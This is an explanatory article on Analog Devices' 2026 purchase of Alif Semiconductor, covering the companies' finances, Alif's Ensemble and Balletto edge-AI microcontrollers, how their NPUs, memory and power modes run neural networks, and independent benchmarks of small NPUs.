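# Analog Devices' purchase of Alif Semiconductor

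## The two companies and the kind of chip being bought

Analog Devices (ADI), a large American maker of chips that measure, convert and power real-world signals, bought Alif Semiconductor in 2026. Alif, a private company in Pleasanton, California, designs small low-power chips that can run neural networks inside a device. The companies announced the deal on 9 September, at a price of $1.35 billion in cash plus up to $200 million more that ADI may pay later. On 3 November, Analog Devices (2026) announced that it had completed the purchase.

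### A motor, a sensor and a small battery

The electric motor that drives a factory pump turns on bearings, which are rings of steel balls that slowly wear out. Once a ball or its track has a pit, every pass over the pit causes a small knock, and the knocks repeat at a rate that depends on the bearing's dimensions and the motor's speed. If a maintenance crew finds the pit early, it can replace the bearing on a quiet day instead of stopping the plant. The factory might therefore attach a matchbox-sized sensor to the motor's casing to detect the knocks. The sensor runs on a small battery to avoid the work of laying a cable to each of several hundred motors.

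Vibration is a continuous quantity, so the first parts to handle it are analog chips, which work with quantities such as voltage, sound or temperature and not only ones and zeros. A sensing element turns the vibration into a tiny, varying voltage. An amplifier enlarges that voltage, and a data converter measures it thousands of times a second and outputs each measurement as a number. Other analog chips keep the battery's power supply steady. ADI's traditional business is parts like these.

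The numbers then go to a microcontroller, a small, cheap, low-power computer on one chip that controls the device it sits in, such as a washing machine or thermostat. It usually reads a number, compares it with a limit, and switches something on or off. On the motor, it could set off an alarm whenever the shaking passes a set level. This rule will catch a bearing that is about to seize. It is worse at detecting an early pit, because the pit's faint knocks can disappear under the hum of the motor and pump, and their pattern shifts as the load and speed change.

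A neural network can learn that pattern from examples. Engineers first train it on larger computers, using recordings from healthy and damaged bearings. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and the engineers then copy those weights into the sensor. The sensor can now pass a new stretch of vibration, say one second, through the network and get a score for "healthy" or "worn". Each run of a trained model on new data is called an inference. Edge AI means running the trained model in the device that gathers the data, not in a data center.

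Almost all the work in an inference is multiplication and addition. One network layer that connects 256 inputs to 64 outputs needs 256 × 64 = 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, and a useful network has several layers. An ordinary microcontroller can do only a few of these operations at a time, and it draws current for as long as it works. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a circuit built to do many of them at once, so the chip can finish sooner and return to sleep mode.

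The sensor could instead send all its measurements to a data center, where computers have ample power. If the converter takes 20,000 measurements a second at two bytes each, one motor produces 40,000 bytes a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day. A common coin cell holds roughly 0.7 watt-hours, and a radio that drew 15 milliwatts continuously would drain it in about two days. If the sensor runs the network itself, it only has to send a few bytes, and the radio can stay off nearly all the time. A processor that drew 15 milliwatts continuously would drain the battery just as fast, so the sensor has to sleep most of the time.

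Sending data also takes time and requires a connection, which a pump in a basement or beside a remote pipeline may not have. The delay hardly matters for a bearing, since the damage usually grows over weeks, but a robot arm that meets a person's hand cannot wait for a reply from a distant data center. Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had backed Alif since 2019, makes this general case for edge AI in *Alif Semiconductor is joining Analog Devices* (2026). It says that for a growing number of devices, the cloud is too slow, uses too much power or is impractical.

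The gigabytes overstate the case a little, because few designers would stream everything. A sensor can record one second of vibration every hour, which comes to less than a megabyte a day, or it can calculate a few simple statistics on an ordinary microcontroller and send only those. An NPU has a clearer advantage when the signal carries a lot of information and the device must monitor it most of the time, as with speech, camera images or a heartbeat. Arm, the British company that licenses its processor core and NPU designs to Alif, lists many such uses in *Building the Future of Edge AI*, including wearable health monitors and smart assistants. It also lists predictive diagnostics, the industry's term for jobs like the one on the motor.

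### Analog Devices

ADI could supply most of the motor sensor without Alif. *ANALOG DEVICES INC*, edgar.tools' summary of the company's November 2025 annual filing, lists data converters, amplifiers, power management chips, radio chips and sensors among ADI's products. It also lists edge processors and software, so ADI was already selling some digital computing before it bought Alif. ADI sells directly to manufacturers, through distributors and online. It calls AI that senses, reasons and acts locally on physical signals "Physical Intelligence".

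Analog Devices also earns money from the data centers whose workload edge AI is supposed to reduce. Its 2025 annual report described its role there as power management, precision monitoring, and fast electrical and optical connections. These chips deliver power and data to the processors that run AI models, and demand for them rises as companies build more data centers.

ADI's business was very good when the purchase closed. Faisal (2026) reported in *Analog Devices Beats Forecasts With a Record $15.2 Billion Year* that ADI had record revenue of $15.2 billion in the fiscal year ending 31 October 2026, 38 percent more than the year before. Operating income doubled to $5.86 billion. The up-front price of Alif equals about one month of ADI's sales.

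ADI divides its revenue among four markets. The fourth-quarter figures below are from Faisal. The last column adds them to the nine-month figures that Analog Devices (2026) published in August.

| Market | Fourth quarter ($ billion) | Share of the quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Full fiscal year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 2.19 | 50% | 55% | 7.5 |
| Automotive | 1.04 | 24% | 21% | 3.7 |
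| Communications | 0.71 | 16% | 81% | 2.4 |
| Consumer | 0.43 | 10% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.37 | 100% | 42% | 15.2 |

Half of ADI's sales go to industrial customers, such as the makers of the motor sensor. Consumer products bring in a tenth, and their sales grew the most slowly. This matters for Alif because several of the products that edge AI companies talk about most, such as smart watches and earphones, are consumer goods, the market where ADI sells the least.

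Analog Devices assigns each sale to one of the four lines by weighing the chip's technical characteristics, who bought it, where it was shipped and what product it will go into, and it sometimes moves products from one market to another later. An Alif chip in a motor sensor would presumably count as industrial and the same chip in a watch as consumer, so none of the lines would show how much Alif sells. ADI named data centers in August, together with industrial customers, as the leading source of its growth, but data centers have no line of their own, so the table does not show how much of the record year depended on the building of AI data centers.

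ADI's growth may also be about to pause. The company expects revenue of about $4.4 billion in the quarter after its record quarter, which would be roughly flat, and Faisal reports that ADI's shares slipped on the forecast.

### Alif Semiconductor

Syed Ali and Reza Kazerounian, who had both run large chip businesses, founded Alif in 2019. Ali, the chief executive, had co-founded Cavium, which made processors for network equipment. Kleiner Perkins says he took Cavium public in 2007, saw it grow to more than $1 billion in annual revenue and sold it to the chipmaker Marvell for more than $6 billion. Kazerounian, the president, came from the part of the industry that makes smaller, cheaper chips. Clarke reported in *MCU startup Alif samples two AI-enabled families* that Kazerounian was general manager of the microcontroller and connectivity unit at Atmel until Microchip, a larger rival, bought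 the company in 2016. Before that, according to Kleiner Perkins, he led businesses at the chipmaker Freescale with combined annual revenue of more than $2.7 billion.

They hired people with similar histories. Zaheer Syed had spent more than 17 years at Cavium, and Joy Wu had managed its finances through the sale to Marvell. Edward Youssoufian had held senior chip design posts at NXP and Atmel, and Mike Yousef had led a business at STMicroelectronics with over $1.2 billion in annual revenue. Kleiner Perkins presents this experience as a main reason for its first investment, which it made when Alif was "still an idea". The firm wrote this on the day Alif was sold, when an investor would naturally praise the founders, but the careers are a matter of record. They help explain why investors would fund a newcomer to compete with companies that have sold microcontrollers for decades.

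The founders complained that those incumbents had designed their chips for control. A customer who wanted to run a neural network on one had to give up battery life, speed, security or size. When Alif came out of secrecy in September 2021, Ali said in its launch announcement, carried by Wireless Design Online (2021), that the company wanted to give developers efficient AI, wireless links, security and long battery life in a single product. He claimed, "This just didn't exist until now." Electronic Design wrote at the time that Kazerounian and Ali were taking on NXP, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments.

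Alif launched two families of chips. Ensemble, for devices with wired connections, had one to four processor cores, and Alif suggested it for smart home products, appliances, shop payment terminals and robots. Crescendo had the same range of cores and added satellite positioning, a built-in SIM and a radio for the low-speed cellular networks that serve meters and trackers. At that stage Alif was only sampling, which means sending early units to possible customers to try. It later added Balletto, a family with a Bluetooth radio. On 8 September 2026, the day before the sale became public, Alif Semiconductor (2026) introduced a low-cost starter kit for developers to try Ensemble or Balletto chips.

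Alif's simplest chips are single-core microcontrollers. Its largest, which it calls fusion processors, combine microcontroller cores with larger cores that can run Linux, an operating system normally found on full-sized computers. Electronic Design's *Analog Devices to Buy Edge Processor Startup for $1.35 Billion* distinguishes these chips from conventional microcontrollers because they put processing, memory, security, graphics, wireless links, power management and NPUs on one piece of silicon. This slightly overstates the difference, since microcontrollers with their own memory, radio and security circuits were common well before 2021. Alif's first chips were unusual because they had an NPU and because one family ranged from a simple controller to a small Linux computer.

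Much less is public about who buys Alif's chips. When Analog Devices announced the deal, it said the chips were already shipping in production and had "design wins" with leading consumer and industrial customers, but it did not name them. A design win is a customer's decision to build a chip into a product. It can lead to orders for millions of chips, or for very few if the product sells badly or never goes on sale. The claim about production is firmer, since it means Alif had moved beyond the samples of 2021, but Analog Devices did not say how many chips Alif had shipped.

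## How an Alif chip runs a neural network

The Ensemble E4 is a useful example because it contains almost everything Alif designs except the Linux cores and the radio. It has two processor cores, three NPUs, memory, a camera pipeline and a security processor on one chip. Alif split most of these parts between a small, low-power section that can stay on for a long time and a larger, faster section that stays off until needed.

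### The parts of the Ensemble E4

Both cores are Cortex-M55s, an Arm design for microcontrollers. According to the chip's datasheet, Alif Semiconductor's *Ensemble Family E4 Series* (2026), one runs at up to 160 MHz (160 million clock cycles a second) and the other at up to 400 MHz. Both do the same amount of work per cycle. The slower core is more efficient, partly because Alif built its section of the chip from transistors that leak less current. Every transistor leaks a little current even when idle, and faster types generally leak more.

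Each core has its own NPU, an Arm design called the Ethos-U55. Both cores can also use a third NPU, the newer Ethos-U85. Arm licenses these designs to other chipmakers too. The basic operation in all three NPUs is the multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Alif rates each NPU by its theoretical maximum speed in GOPS, or billions of arithmetic operations per second.

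| NPU | Section of the chip | Top clock speed | MACs per cycle | Alif's rating | Networks it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Ethos-U55 | Efficient | 160 MHz | 128 | 46 GOPS | Convolutional, recurrent |
| Large Ethos-U55 | Fast | 400 MHz | 256 | 204 GOPS | Convolutional, recurrent |
| Ethos-U85 | Fast | 400 MHz | 256 | 204 GOPS | Convolutional, recurrent, transformer |

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image or a sound recording to find patterns. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep a summary of the earlier steps. Transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, compare the parts of a sequence with one another.

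The E4 has two kinds of memory. Its 5.5 megabytes of MRAM store data in tiny magnetic elements that keep their contents without power, so the program and the network's weights normally stay there. Its 9.75 megabytes of SRAM are much faster but lose their contents when the power goes off, unless the chip uses a small current to keep them. Of the SRAM, 8 megabytes are shared, 1.25 megabytes belong to the fast core, and half a megabyte belongs to the efficient core. Each core can read its own memory in a single clock cycle.

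The camera pipeline prepares pictures for the NPUs. Each pixel of a typical color sensor records only red, green or blue, so a circuit called an image signal processor fills in the missing colors. It also corrects the exposure and white balance, then crops and shrinks the picture to the network's input size. It handles pictures of up to 1920 × 1080 pixels, at up to 60 a second. A separate circuit can compress them as JPEG files. A core could do all this in software, but it would have to stay awake to process about two million pixels per picture.

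The security block, which Alif calls the secure enclave, is an isolated processor with its own memory. It starts before the other cores and keeps them from running while it checks the installed software's digital signature, which will not match if someone has altered the software. The enclave also stores the cryptographic keys and decides which parts of the chip may use which areas of memory. Two other circuits can decrypt data as it arrives from external memory, so a manufacturer can keep a trained model there in encrypted form, unreadable to anyone who removes the memory chip.

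### The E6, the E8 and Balletto

The E6 adds one Cortex-A32 core to the E4, and the E8 adds two. These 800 MHz cores can run Linux, so the E6 and E8 are fusion processors. The NPUs, memory and connections are the same in all three chips, according to CNX Software's *Alif Ensemble E4, E6, and E8*. A manufacturer could therefore add a Linux touchscreen interface to a product and keep most of its sensor software. Alif's first-generation chips, the E1, E3, E5 and E7, have no U85. They were already in volume production when Alif launched the second generation, New Electronics reported.

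Balletto resembles the efficient section of an E4 with a radio added. Alif Semiconductor (2025) based it on the single-core E1 and added Bluetooth Low Energy and 802.15.4, the radio standard used by smart home networks such as Thread and Zigbee. According to Alif Semiconductor's *Balletto*, a separate processor runs the wireless software, which leaves the main core free for the application. Mouser's *Alif Semiconductor Balletto B1 DevKit & StartKit* lists the first model, the B1, with one 160 MHz Cortex-M55, one small U55, 2 megabytes of SRAM and 1.8 megabytes of non-volatile memory. That is suitable for an earphone or a health monitor that detects a few patterns. Balletto is poorly suited to language models or detailed video because it has neither a fast core nor a U85.

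### From a sound to a photograph

A battery-powered security camera in a shop should photograph a burglar, but analyzing video all night would soon drain its battery. Sound carries far less data than video, so the camera can leave its image sensor off while it listens for breaking glass.

The microphone connects to a low-power audio input in the efficient section. A data-transfer circuit moves the sound samples into the efficient core's memory, and the core can sleep until a block of sound is ready. The core then converts the block into a grid of numbers showing how loud each pitch was at each moment. The small U55 runs the grid through a small network and produces a score for "breaking glass". The program, the sound and the network must all fit in half a megabyte for the rest of the chip to stay off.

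If the score is low, the efficient core goes back to sleep. Otherwise, it sends a request to the secure enclave, which wakes the rest of the chip. Alif describes this sequence for its first-generation chips, and the E4 has the same arrangement of regions. Power then reaches the MRAM, the shared SRAM, the fast core and the U85.

The camera takes a picture, and the image signal processor writes a small version of it into the shared SRAM. The U85 runs a larger network on the picture to look for a person. If it finds one, the fast core saves a compressed photograph and passes it to a separate Wi-Fi chip, because the E4 has no radio. The fast section then shuts down, and the efficient core keeps listening.

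When Alif launched its first products, Electronic Design described this as waking the chip in an "escalated way". Software sets the rules for what should be on, and hardware controllers switch seven separate areas of the E4 on and off. The U85 is in a different area from the fast core, so the efficient core could in principle use it while the fast core stays off.

The small network has to be sensitive enough to catch the breaking glass, because otherwise the larger network never runs and the camera takes no photograph. A false alarm uses a little energy, but the larger network can correct it. An engineer would therefore set the small network's threshold low and accept some unnecessary waking.

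### Why this saves energy

The energy a chip uses is its power multiplied by the time it spends at that power. With both cores and all three NPUs working, the E4 typically draws 70 milliamps at 3.3 volts, or 231 milliwatts, according to Alif Semiconductor. The efficient core running alone at 76.8 MHz draws 2.1 milliamps, or about 7 milliwatts, which is one thirty-third as much. The 7-milliwatt figure excludes the small NPU.

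Suppose the camera listens all day and wakes everything 100 times, for half a second each time. Listening uses 7 milliwatts for 86,400 seconds, or about 600 joules. Waking everything adds 231 milliwatts for 50 seconds, or about 12 joules. Two lithium AA batteries hold roughly 9 watt-hours, enough to run this chip for about seven weeks. If everything stayed on, they would last 39 hours. The microphone, image sensor and Wi-Fi chip would shorten both times.

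Almost all the energy in this example goes into listening, so each false alarm adds little to the total. The camera would have to wake about 5,000 times a day, or once every 17 seconds, before the fast section used as much energy as the efficient one.

A device that does not need to listen continuously can save much more power. In STOP mode, its deepest sleep, the E4 draws about 1 microamp, or 3.6 microamps if it keeps 256 kilobytes of the efficient core's memory powered. If the motor sensor slept in this mode and woke its efficient core for one second every minute, the chip would draw about 39 microamps on average and run for seven or eight months on a 0.7 watt-hour coin cell. The same cell would last about four days if the core never slept.

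The E4 takes 5 milliseconds to enter its deep sleep mode, called STOP, and 1.1 milliseconds to wake from it, so STOP is a bad choice for a device that has to react thousands of times a second. A lighter sleep called STANDBY draws 60 microamps, and the chip can leave it in 5 microseconds.

The NPUs save energy by finishing sooner, which Alif Semiconductor gives as a reason a small battery can support AI. With both cores running and no NPU, the E4 draws 21 milliamps, so turning on all three NPUs multiplies the current by 3.3. That still saves energy if the NPUs finish the work more than 3.3 times as fast as the cores would. An NPU that can do 256 MACs per cycle should easily be fast enough on a suitable network, but it may not be on a network it can only partly accelerate.

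### Getting a model onto the chip

Engineers usually train a network with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. The Ethos NPUs work with integers and use 8-bit weights, which can take only 256 different values. Engineers therefore have to convert the network before it can run on an NPU, a step called quantization.

They choose a range that covers the weights and divide it into 255 equal steps. If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.137 is 34.9 steps from zero, so it becomes the integer 35. When the chip later multiplies by 35 and allows for the step size, it is using a weight of 0.1373, which is very close to the original. In general, with step size *s* and an optional offset *z*, the conversion is:

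integer = round(*x* / *s* + *z*)

Any result outside the available range takes the nearest value inside it.

A single extreme weight can make the rounding much less accurate. If one weight in the layer were 5, the range would have to run from −5 to 5, and each step would be ten times as large. The weight of 0.137 would become 3 steps, or 0.118, an error of 14 percent. Engineers often choose a narrower range and clip the few values outside it to the nearest limit. They then test the converted network, because rounding errors can add up over many layers.

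In return, the weights take up a quarter of the memory. The arithmetic also uses less energy. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy of an 8-bit integer MAC at about one twentieth of the 32-bit floating-point version. Networks usually tolerate the rounding well because they contain a lot of redundancy.

The engineers save the converted network in TensorFlow Lite format, which Arm's compiler, *Vela*, requires. Vela identifies which of the network's operations, such as convolutions and additions, the NPU can run. It packs those into special blocks, with compressed weights that the NPU expands as it reads them. It leaves the other operations unchanged, and the Cortex-M55 runs them with ordinary software. At run time, a small program on the Cortex-M55 works through the file in order and hands the special blocks to the NPU.

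An operation may run on the core even if the NPU supports it in principle. Arm's *Supported Ops*, a list for an earlier version of Vela, sets conditions for the operations, and any that don't meet them run on the core. Arm keeps extending the support, and in February 2025 it added three-dimensional convolution for the U85 and a special case of image resizing for the U55. A newer compiler may therefore make a product faster with the same chip and model.

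The NPU typically does 95 percent or more of the work, according to Electronics Media's *The challenge of integration*, and the core can sleep in the meantime. The remaining 5 percent can still slow the network considerably. Suppose the core is 30 times slower per operation, and the NPU would need 100 milliseconds to run the whole network. The NPU then takes 95 milliseconds for its share, and the core takes 5 × 30 = 150 milliseconds for the rest. The core accounts for over 60 percent of the total time, and the network takes almost two and a half times as long as it would on the NPU alone.

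Developers can also run models built in PyTorch, the framework researchers use for most new models. Alif added support on the E4, E6 and E8 for ExecuTorch, a version of PyTorch's software for small devices. Arm used ExecuTorch to show a small language model running on an E8 at a PyTorch conference in October 2025, according to Electronics Media's *Alif Semiconductor elevates generative AI at the edge*.

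### Where 204 GOPS comes from

Alif's rating for the U85 is a short multiplication. The NPU contains enough circuits for 256 MACs per clock cycle. Each MAC counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and the clock runs at 400 million cycles a second:

256 × 2 × 400,000,000 = 204.8 billion operations per second

The same calculation gives 204.8 GOPS for the large U55 and about 41 GOPS (128 × 2 × 160 million) for the small one. Alif states 46 GOPS for the small U55, which would require a clock of about 180 MHz, but the datasheet gives a maximum of 160 MHz.

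Alif Semiconductor's *Ensemble + Gen AI* advertises more than 450 GOPS for the chip's three NPUs combined. A product would reach that total only by running suitable work on all three at once. A single transformer would run on the U85 and could use at most 204 GOPS. Arm offers the U85 in sizes up to 2,048 MACs per cycle, which reaches 4 trillion operations per second at 1 GHz, so Alif's version has about a twentieth of the top speed. XPU.pub (2024) notes that even the largest version is slower than the NPUs in phones and PCs.

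The calculation assumes that all 256 MAC circuits have numbers to work on in every cycle. Those numbers have to come from memory. If each MAC needed a new one-byte weight every cycle, the U85 would have to read 256 bytes per cycle, or 102.4 gigabytes a second. The shared SRAM can supply at most 12.8 gigabytes a second, when the U85 reads both halves of the SRAM at once. The MRAM delivers 16 bytes at a time at 66 MHz, which is at most 1.06 gigabytes a second. Each of the two external memory connections can carry 0.8 gigabytes a second.

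| Where the weights are | Fastest read rate | Most the U85 can do if it uses each weight once | Share of 204.8 GOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SRAM | 12.8 GB/s | 25.6 GOPS | 12.5% |
| MRAM | 1.06 GB/s | 2.1 GOPS | 1.0% |
| External memory, one connection | 0.8 GB/s | 1.6 GOPS | 0.8% |

Some layers use each weight only once. A layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs, for example, needs 16,384 MACs, which the U85 could do in 64 cycles, or 0.16 microseconds. Reading the weights takes 1.3 microseconds from SRAM or 15.5 from MRAM, so the MAC circuits would be idle most of that time.

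Convolutional layers are much easier to supply with weights. A filter that slides over a grid of 48 × 48 positions uses the same weights 2,304 times, so the NPU can read them once and keep them in its own small memory. To reach its maximum speed, the U85 has to use each weight at least 8 times if it comes from SRAM and 97 times if it comes from MRAM. Deep inside an image network, the grid may shrink to 6 × 6, so the NPU uses each weight 36 times, which is enough for SRAM but not for MRAM. The real minimums are slightly higher because the NPU also has to read its inputs and write its results, but compression lowers them by reducing the number of bytes per weight.

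The U85 can also reduce this traffic by chaining certain operations, so that a result goes straight into the next step without first being written to SRAM and read back. Arm claims that the design can keep its MAC circuits up to 85 percent busy on popular networks, which would be 174 GOPS on the E4. Because this is the designer's best case, it is a reasonable upper limit for real work.

### What a transformer needs

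A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In the sentence "The pump stopped because its bearing had worn out", the model has to connect "its" with "pump". It does this through a step called attention.

For each token, the model calculates three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query for "its" with the key for every token the model can see by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A high total means that the other token is relevant. The model turns the totals into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the tokens' values. If "pump" gets a share of 0.7, most of what the model adds to "its" comes from "pump". For all tokens at once, this is:

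attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each query, and softmax is the function that turns totals into shares.

In a convolutional layer, every multiplication uses a weight that has been fixed since training. The same is true when a transformer calculates its queries, keys and values, so a U55 could do that part. But *QK*ᵀ multiplies two tables that the chip has just calculated from the user's input, so it needs an operation that can multiply two changing tables. Arm added one, called MATMUL, to the U85. It also added TRANSPOSE, which swaps the rows and columns of a table (the ᵀ in the formula), GATHER, which can look up the numbers for each token, and ARGMAX, which can pick the highest-scoring next token.

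On a chip with only U55s, the compiler would generally leave such operations to the core. The network might still run, but each layer would stop at the attention step while the core did the multiplication. That work grows quickly with the length of the text, because comparing 256 tokens with one another takes 65,536 comparisons, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples that. Arm reports that a model called TinyLlama runs entirely on the U85.

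Alif calls its chips the first microcontrollers to accelerate transformers in hardware. At the launch, an Arm executive supported the narrower claim that this was the first such chip with a U85, though Arm gains from Alif's sales. Transformers are also useful for speech and images, and the models for those tasks can be smaller than those that write text.

### How large a language model fits

With 8-bit weights, each of a model's parameters takes one byte. The E4's MRAM can therefore hold a model of up to about 5.5 million parameters, or fewer in practice because the program also needs space. If the device loads a model into the shared SRAM from elsewhere, the limit is about 8 million parameters, reduced by the space the model's working data takes up. Compression raises these limits by an amount that depends on the model.

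That working data grows with each token the model generates, because the chip keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recalculating them. A model with 6 layers, and keys and values of 288 numbers each, needs 2 × 6 × 288 = 3,456 bytes per token at 8 bits per number, or almost 0.9 megabytes for 256 tokens.

Arm demonstrated a model near this size, with 15 million parameters, that it had trained on 21 million short stories. The model could continue a children's story from a sentence the user typed. Arm converted the whole model to integers and gave it the fixed input size that the U85 requires. The demonstration ran on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to test designs, with 512 MACs per cycle and a clock of only 32 MHz. The model produced about 8 tokens a second, which Arm compares to human reading speed.

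Writing one token takes roughly one MAC per parameter, so 8 tokens a second need about 120 million MACs a second. The test chip's theoretical maximum was 16.4 billion, so it was using less than 1 percent of its capacity. Slow memory is probably a large part of the reason, because a language model that writes one token at a time uses each weight about once per token, the worst case in the table above.

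Arm's model would not fit comfortably inside an E4, because its weights alone would take up 15 of the chip's 15.25 megabytes of MRAM and SRAM. Alif claims on its product page that the on-chip SRAM "eliminates the need for external memories", which is believable for a network that recognizes sounds or objects but not for this one. With the weights in external memory, the E4 could read them all in about 19 milliseconds over one connection, so it could generate at most 53 tokens a second, which is still faster than anyone reads. However, the extra memory chip would add cost and use power every time the model generates a token.

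Larger models quickly become impractical. One with a billion parameters, still small for a chatbot, would need a gigabyte of memory, about 65 times what the E4 has. At 0.8 gigabytes a second, the chip would take at least 1.25 seconds per token, or about half a minute for a 25-token sentence. When Alif advertises generative AI on 36 milliwatts, as in Alif Semiconductor's *Benchmark results from Alif’s latest GenAI MCUs* (2025), it therefore means models closer in size to Arm's storyteller. Arm recommends such models for narrow subjects. Explaining a machine's error codes might be a realistic use, but open-ended conversation would still need a data center or a much larger chip.

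## What tests show about speed and power use

In August 2025 Alif published three performance figures from its own tests of its second-generation chips. An E4 draws 36 milliwatts while running a small language model that writes a story from a user's prompt. The chips also detect objects in a picture in under 2 milliseconds and classify a picture in under 8. Independent researchers have tested one of Alif's older chips and several competing ones, and their results give some idea of how plausible Alif's figures are.

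### Alif's figures for the E4, E6 and E8

Alif Semiconductor did not give the language model's name, its size or the number of tokens the E4 generated per second. It also did not say what the 36 milliwatts covered. A model as large as Arm's 15-million-parameter story-writing model would need an external memory chip, and the 36 milliwatts may or may not include that chip's power. For the picture tests, Alif did not name the models or give the picture sizes or accuracy.

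Alif Semiconductor's *From idea to reality* (2025), posted the same week, described the results as laboratory tests and promised more detailed specifications "in the coming weeks". Halfacree called the results internal benchmarks in *Alif Publishes Brief Benchmarks for Its Gen AI at the Edge Ensemble*. Alif had been more specific in 2021, naming MobileNetV2, a widely used image network, as the model in an early demonstration.

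Alif's object detection was about four times as fast as its image classification, even though detection usually takes longer on the same picture because it involves locating objects as well as identifying them. Alif presumably used a much smaller network or a much smaller picture for detection.

The E4's datasheet allows a rough check on the power figure. At 3.3 volts, 36 milliwatts is about 11 milliamps. Both cores running without any NPU draw 21 milliamps, so Alif is very unlikely to have kept both cores busy while the model generated text. The chip's design permits the fast core to be off or asleep while the U85 works, and Alif may have run it that way, or it may have counted only part of the chip's power.

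The missing speed is a bigger problem. Arm's story-writing model generated about 8 tokens a second on a slow test chip, and Arm expected a finished chip to be up to ten times as fast. Alif has not said whether it ran a similar model. If it did, a 200-token story at 8 tokens a second would take 25 seconds and use 36 × 25 = 900 millijoules. At 50 tokens a second, close to the limit of one of the E4's external memory connections, the story would take 4 seconds and use 144 millijoules. The slower speed would therefore use about six times as much energy at the same power of 36 milliwatts.

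### Power and energy

A small battery rated at 300 milliamp-hours and 3.7 volts holds 0.3 × 3.7 = 1.11 watt-hours. At 36 milliwatts, it would last about 1.11 / 0.036 = 31 hours if nothing else drew power. A toy that told stories for an hour a day might therefore run for a month, but its loudspeaker and the chip's power use during the other 23 hours would shorten that.

A chip that works in short bursts can draw much more power and still use little energy. ADI already sold such a chip, the MAX78000, a microcontroller with an NPU. Ulkar and Okman (2021), who both worked for ADI, trained a network for it in *Ultra-Low Power Keyword Spotting at the Edge*. The network recognizes ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop", in about one second of sound. It was right 96.3 percent of the time, and each run took 3.5 milliseconds and used 251 microjoules. That is 251 / 3.5 = 72 milliwatts while running,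 twice Alif's figure, but at one run per second the average is 0.25 milliwatts.

Ulkar and Okman also ran the network on an Arm Cortex-M4F core with no accelerator. The run took 905 milliseconds and used 11,200 microjoules. The core drew only about 12 milliwatts, a sixth of the MAX78000's power, but ran so long that it used 45 times as much energy.

Their figure is low partly because they fed raw sound into the network. Most keyword detectors first convert the sound into a grid of pitches. Ulkar and Okman measured 826 microjoules for that conversion, more than three times the energy used for recognition. A figure for the network alone can therefore omit most of the energy a product will use.

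At 0.25 milliwatts, the 1.11 watt-hour battery would last half a year, assuming the chip draws no power between runs. Independent measurements show that this assumption can be far from true.

### A side-by-side test of small NPUs

*Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first side-by-side test of commercial NPUs for microcontrollers. The team, from Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge, compared five chips with an NPU to two without one.

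| Chip | Maker | Processor cores | NPU | Rated GOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX78000 | Analog Devices | Cortex-M4 and RISC-V | ADI's own | 30 |
| HX6538 WE2 | Himax | Cortex-M55 | Arm Ethos-U55 | 512 |
| MCXN947 | NXP | Two Cortex-M33 | eIQ Neutron | 4.8 |
| GAP8 | GreenWaves | RISC-V | GreenWaves' own | 22.65 |
| CV1800B, on a Milk-V Duo board | CVITEK | RISC-V, running Linux | CVITEK's own | 500 |
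| STM32H7A3ZI | STMicroelectronics | Cortex-M7 | None | – |
| ESP32-S3 | Espressif | Tensilica | None | – |

Each chip ran the same five networks. Three classified 32 × 32 pixel pictures, and one detected people in 96 × 96 pixel pictures. The fifth was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal data and so reproduces unusual data poorly. Millar and colleagues trained it on recordings from a machine that simulates motor faults. The autoencoder needs less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of the largest picture network.

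The team converted all the weights to 8 bits and built the networks from operations that every NPU supported. It set the processor cores to 100 MHz on every device except the Milk-V. The Milk-V has no such setting, so the team scaled its times instead. The team then measured the time and power of each stage over ten runs. Initialization sets up the NPU, memory transfer moves the weights and input to where the NPU can use them, and computation runs the network. The team did not compare accuracy.

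Multiplying time by power gives the energy of each stage. These are the results for the largest network, which sorts pictures into ten classes:

| Chip | Initialization | Memory transfer | Computation | Whole run | Idle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX78000 (using its Cortex-M4) | 0.07 ms, 1 µJ | 21.2 ms, 532 µJ | 4.6 ms, 372 µJ | 26.0 ms, 906 µJ | 13 mW |
| NXP MCXN947 | 0.24 ms, 6 µJ | 0.8 ms, 20 µJ | 24.9 ms, 904 µJ | 26.0 ms, 931 µJ | 24 mW |
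| Himax WE2 | 2.6 ms, 238 µJ | 0.1 ms, 12 µJ | 8.3 ms, 954 µJ | 11.1 ms, 1,204 µJ | 89 mW |
| GAP8 | 12.9 ms, 1,332 µJ | 2.7 ms, 103 µJ | 77.4 ms, 9,073 µJ | 93.1 ms, 10,510 µJ | 34 mW |

The MAX78000 did the arithmetic fastest of these four, but it spent 82 percent of its time and 59 percent of its energy on memory transfer. Its NPU has a separate memory that the core has to fill. A device that always runs the same network can leave the weights there and avoid most of this time and energy use. Ulkar and Okman presumably did so, because their time of 3.5 milliseconds is too short to include a 20-millisecond transfer.

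The WE2 finished the whole run in less than half the time the MAX78000 took but used a third more energy. Initialization accounted for a fifth of the WE2's energy and nearly all of the Milk-V's. The Milk-V finished the arithmetic of every network in less than a millisecond, but a run of this network used roughly 100 millijoules with initialization and only 0.4 without. The Milk-V would suit a device that starts once and then stays on.

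Without an NPU, the STM32 took 550 milliseconds and used about 30 millijoules, 33 times as much energy as the MAX78000. The ESP32-S3 used more than twice as much energy as the STM32.

The GOPS ratings were a poor guide to these results. The WE2's rating is over 100 times the NXP chip's, but its computation was only three times as fast. Part of the gap arises because the ratings are based on each chip's top clock speed, while the team ran the cores at 100 MHz.

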